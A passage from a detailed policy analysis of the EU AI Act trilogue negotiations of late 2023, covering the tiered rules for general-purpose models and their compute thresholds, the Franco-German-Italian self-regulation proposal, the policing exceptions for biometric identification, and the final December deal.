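The firm might escape the duties for products at scale if its customers were accountants who only typed in questions. The Presidency's note explains "business users" as developers, and accountants do not build anything on the chatbot. They would presumably count as end users, and the firm would have far fewer of them than the threshold of 45 million. The firm would still depend on the model developer. If the Office suspended the model, the chatbot would stop working even if the firm had met all its own duties.

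### What the negotiators agreed

Participants described the meeting as "very bumpy and sluggish", according to Table.Media's *Negotiators make progress on AI Act* (2023). Accounts of its result differ. Morgan Lewis wrote two days later that negotiators had reportedly agreed on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for "high-impact" models, a new term for very capable models. IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023) mentioned only "general guidance". DLA Piper later wrote that the negotiators had seemed close to agreement. The Presidency wrote in the Council of the European Union's note of 24 November that negotiators had explored possible compromises on foundation models and governance but that "no agreements were made".

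The negotiators probably did converge on the general idea, as reported, but they had not agreed on a text, and in that sense the Presidency's account is right. Morgan Lewis itself added that they had not agreed on specific wording and still had to define a high-impact model. The Presidency had brought only an outline, on which it had asked the ambassadors only for early feedback, so the negotiators could hardly have done more.

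The meeting could therefore produce only political guidance for the drafters, which did not commit the member states to accept the resulting text. This lack of commitment mattered more for the tiered plan than for most, because the plan's effect depended on details that were still missing, above all the compute threshold. A government could support tiers in principle on 24 October and still reject them once it saw which of its companies they would cover.

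By 7 November the Presidency had proposed detailed rules on supervision, as Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reported. Within days France, Germany and other member states were opposing the tiers, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

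## The November breakdown and the December deal

After 24 October the negotiators had six weeks left to settle foundation models and the package on prohibitions and policing. They did not reopen the filter as a political issue. The talks on foundation models, which some observers had thought were close to agreement, broke down first.

### The walkout of 10 November

On Friday 10 November, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting on foundation models and GPAI systems. Table.Media reported that they left because the Spanish Presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, told IAPP that he would have put the Act's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%" (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). Five days later he was back at 50-50.

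The trouble had started inside the Council. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), members of the Council's telecommunications working party spoke against any regulation of foundation models on 9 November, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. This account seems to merge two meetings. Parliament takes no part in the Council's working parties, so its representatives must have ended the next day's technical meeting early.

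IAPP reported that France and Germany led the opposition because they thought the rules would hurt Europe's own generative AI companies, such as the French start-up Mistral. Italy joined them. The Council adopts most laws by a qualified majority, which normally requires 55% of the member states representing 65% of the EU's population. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so they could have blocked the whole Act with the support of one more government.

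### The Franco-German-Italian paper

On 18 November the three governments circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in the uses of AI rather than in the technology, so the Act should regulate GPAI systems and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They opposed imposing "un-tested norms" on models and rejected a two-tier approach.

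The mandatory part was a model card, a published description of each model that would include, for example, its number of parameters, its intended uses and limits, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check the cards, and other companies could report breaches to it. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches, the EU could create sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

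The cards would have contained much of what the Presidency wanted every developer to document. The governments and the Presidency disagreed mainly about enforcement and the extra duties for the most capable models. Concern for European start-ups does not explain this disagreement well, because American companies were far more likely than Mistral or Aleph Alpha to build models that reached the Presidency's top tier, where most of the heavy duties lay. The objection makes more sense if the governments expected their own companies to reach that tier soon, or feared that the EU would later extend those duties to every developer.

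Reuters expected the paper to speed up the negotiations, in a report that Euronews published as *EU AI Act* (2023). But Parliament rejected it, and the MEPs handling the file cancelled a meeting planned for 20 November. Table.Media concluded that binding rules on models would probably not win a qualified majority in the Council. The Presidency said only that it appreciated the contribution and would continue its efforts.

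Critics outside the institutions disputed the idea that rules would hold Europe back. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). Open Future, which works on open-source policy, argued in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* that tiered rules need not disadvantage open-source developers. The ethics institute AI4People pointed out in *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) that the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, also wanted the EU to regulate foundation models. This fits Mozilla's point that, without such regulation, small firms would have to fix flaws in someone else's model.

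### The Presidency's text of 28 November

Another technical meeting on 27 November brought no progress on models, as Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. On 28 November the Presidency sent the ambassadors a full legal text in a Council of the European Union note. In it, foundation models became "general-purpose AI models" and the very capable ones "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

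The new text corrected the definition of the top class. A model had high-impact capabilities if they "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, so a developer could no longer avoid the top class by arguing that its model only equalled the best one on the market. The law would presume such capabilities above 10^26 FLOPs, and a significant impact on the EU market once a model had 10,000 registered business users there. Either presumption put the model in the top class. The developer then had two weeks to notify the Commission, and could argue that its model was an exception and posed no systemic risk.

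In October the user threshold had applied to products. Moving it to models removed the overlapping duties, because the chatbot firm with 12,000 business customers would no longer have had to repeat the model developer's red-teaming. But it created an inconsistency between the definition, which required high-impact capabilities, and the classification rule, which a model could meet through popularity alone. A modest translation model with 10,000 small shops as customers would have been in the same class as the world's most advanced models.

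Codes of practice were the main concession to the three governments. Developers, authorities and other interested parties would draw up a code, and the Commission could approve it. A developer that followed an approved code would be presumed to comply with the law. One that did not would have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Presidency also planned to mention model cards in the preamble. But the two tiers remained, and the codes of practice, unlike the codes in the joint paper, were a way to meet binding duties.

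### From 10^26 to 10^25

The negotiators changed the model rules again before the Act became law.

| | October plan | Text of 28 November | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the top class | Training compute, without a figure | 10^26 FLOPs or 10,000 business users | 10^25 FLOPs |
| Evaluation of the model | All models | All models | Top class |
| Documentation, and information for firms that build on the model | All models | All models | All models, except open-source ones outside the top class |
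| Red-teaming | By vetted outsiders, for the top class and products at scale | No separate duty | Top class, but the developer's own staff may do it |
| Regular independent audits | Top class | No such duty | No such duty, though the AI Office can evaluate a model |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Top class and products at scale | Top class | Top class |
| Incident reports and cybersecurity | No such duty | Top class | Top class |
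| Copyright policy and summary of training content | All models | All models | All models |
| Marking AI-generated output | Providers of systems | Providers of models | Providers of systems |

The largest loss between October and the adopted Act is the requirement that vetted outsiders examine a top-class model before release. Under the Act, the developer must test the model and report serious incidents. Dropping the outside check addresses Google's complaint that qualified testers were scarce, but it means relying more on what developers report about themselves. Energy use, which Parliament had wanted to limit, returned only as an item in the technical documentation.

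Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten brought GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, within its scope, according to outside estimates. These put the model's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is above the adopted threshold but below the November one. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training data, about the size of Meta's Llama 2, would fall far below both. Its training compute would be 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs by a common estimate, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

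GPT-4 would probably have entered the class in November anyway, because of its business users. In the adopted Act, the number of users no longer triggers classification by itself, but is one of the criteria the Commission considers when designating a model below the compute threshold. The top class therefore gained powerful models that few companies used and lost popular but weak ones.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025. The first year of the duties, without fines, resembles the observation period the three governments had asked for, except that the duties were already binding.

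In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) welcome the move towards regulating general-purpose models in advance but question whether the rules are enforceable and democratically legitimate. Codes of practice make the concern about legitimacy more pressing, because unelected people supply much of the detail.

### The package on prohibitions and policing

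The other large dispute was about police use of AI, above all real-time remote biometric identification. This usually means comparing the faces of passers-by with a watch list while they are still in front of the camera. Parliament wanted to ban it in publicly accessible places, without exceptions. The Commission had proposed a ban on police use with three exceptions, and the Council had widened those exceptions.

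In the Council of the European Union's note of 17 October, the Presidency proposed a trade in which Parliament would accept fewer bans and the practices it gave up banning would count as high-risk. The proposal would let the police use real-time identification to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of serious crimes. The Commission had allowed this last use for all 32 offences on the list for the European Arrest Warrant, an EU procedure for handing over suspects, but the Presidency kept 16 of them.

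The list of crimes shrank from 16 in October to 13 in the Council of the European Union's note of 24 November. The Presidency had removed racism and xenophobia, robbery, arson and sabotage, and added the hijacking of aircraft and ships. It had also raised the threshold for the maximum sentence a crime must carry from at least three years to at least four. During the December trilogue the Council tabled a list of 19, which brought back robbery, arson and sabotage and added computer crime, environmental crime and trafficking in cultural goods. The adopted Act lists 16 crimes, though the selection differs from October's.

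The October package would have let police scan faces at a railway station for a man who had burned down a warehouse a month earlier. The November draft would not have allowed this, but the Council's December list would have. The adopted Act does not allow it because arson is not on its list.

Parliament had wanted to ban emotion recognition in workplaces, education, law enforcement and border control. The October package offered either a limited ban in all four areas or a ban only in workplaces and education. The Presidency chose the second option in November, with an exception for medical and safety reasons, and this became part of the Act. Bristows' *EU's AI Act crosses the finishing line* illustrates the exception with a system that detects when a truck driver is falling asleep. An employer may not use software to judge whether call-centre staff sound bored, but border guards may use similar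 software on travellers if it meets the high-risk requirements. Researchers have serious doubts about whether the technology works at all, so greater reliability at the border cannot be the reason for the difference.

The Presidency was more willing to compromise on facial recognition databases. Governments had already signalled in October that they could accept a ban on building them by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV footage, and the ban became law.

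### The fifth trilogue, 6–8 December

The final round opened in Brussels on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December, with twelve political topics on the Presidency's list. The first session lasted 22 hours and ended without a deal, as Liboreiro reported in *Marathon talks in Brussels fail to reach deal on EU AI Act* (2023). By early Thursday the negotiators had agreed provisional terms on models, but disagreement over policing held up the rest. According to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, under those terms the Commission would keep a list of models with systemic risk, and all providers of general-purpose AI would publish detailed summaries of their training content.

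The German news site netzpolitik.org made the Council's demands public by publishing the text the governments had put forward. In an accompanying article, *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning described a split among Parliament's negotiators. Tudorache seems to have supported the text for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of Parliament's Social Democrats, whose party governed Spain and wanted the country's Council presidency to end with a success. Benifei, also a Social Democrat, opposed it. Parliament's side eventually agreed on counter-demands with more prohibitions.

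The negotiators met again on Friday and reached a deal late that evening. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, said in his *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) that the talks took 37 hours in total.

Parliament's main concession was to give up the complete ban on real-time identification. In return it obtained tighter rules, some of them stricter than the Council's text. For example, the Act gives police 24 hours to request authorisation after an urgent use, while the Council's text gave them 48. Another safeguard is weaker than in the Council's text, which required a judge to authorise each use. The Act also accepts an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding.

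Parliament did better on predictive policing. The October package would only have banned restricting a person's rights based solely on an AI prediction. The Council's December text would similarly have banned placing someone under investigation on that basis alone. The Act bans the prediction itself if it rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Police can still use software that supports a human assessment based on objective facts about a crime, so the ban's reach depends largely on how strictly courts read "solely".

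It is harder to say which side won on biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as religion or sexual orientation from their bodies or faces. The governments wanted to allow it where the trait was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. Henning thought, from the first reports, that Parliament had defeated this. The Act does omit the clause about crimes, but one sentence exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data and also mentions categorisation in law enforcement. That sentence is so badly written that a police force could read it as a general exemption.

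The final rule on searches of recorded footage is close to one of the options from October. Parliament had wanted a judge to approve every search, while the Council had wanted only to classify the systems as high-risk. Under the Act, police need authorisation to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, but not to make the first identification of a possible suspect from facts linked to the crime.

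EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), published the day after the deal, acknowledged some gains for fundamental rights but judged that the Act had not lived up to its potential. That is a fair description of Parliament's result on policing compared with its mandate, although Parliament had added several prohibitions to the Commission's proposal and halved the proposal's list of offences.

### National security, open source and impact assessments

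The governments got most of what they wanted on national security. In October the Presidency had offered Parliament either a short clause preserving the member states' powers or a full exemption for defence with more flexible wording for national security. The November draft followed the second option but also protected national powers over "public security", a term broad enough to cover much ordinary police work. In December the Council dropped that term, excluded systems used only for military or defence purposes, and left national security to the clause on national powers.

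The adopted Act goes further, excluding systems used exclusively for "military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity uses them. The negotiators probably added national security to that list while drafting the final text, since CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal* mentions only military and defence uses among Parliament's concessions. A contractor working for an intelligence service does not have to show that a government entrusted it with the task, which the September compromise would have required. The remaining limit is the word "exclusively", so if the service shares a system with the ordinary police, the police use falls under the Act.

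The dispute about open source ended in a compromise. The Act largely keeps the exemption Parliament had proposed for open-source AI systems. Parliament had wanted no such exemption for foundation models, but the Act exempts their open-source developers from the documentation duties. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and if a model poses systemic risk, all the duties apply.

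Parliament also secured its fundamental rights impact assessment, in the reduced form the Presidency had outlined on 24 November. The Presidency had told the governments that some version was "absolutely necessary" for a deal, and had proposed limiting it to public bodies and private providers of services of general interest. Those covered would not have to repeat work already done under data protection law, and could notify an authority of the results instead of holding a six-week consultation. The Act also requires the assessment from companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, the two uses for which the Presidency had removed the small-firm exemptions in September.

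The technical teams needed until January to put the deal in writing. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency, presented the final text on 24 January 2024, according to a Euractiv article reposted by cur.at. Some of the larger member states resisted parts of the deal until the last days, but the ambassadors approved it on 2 February.
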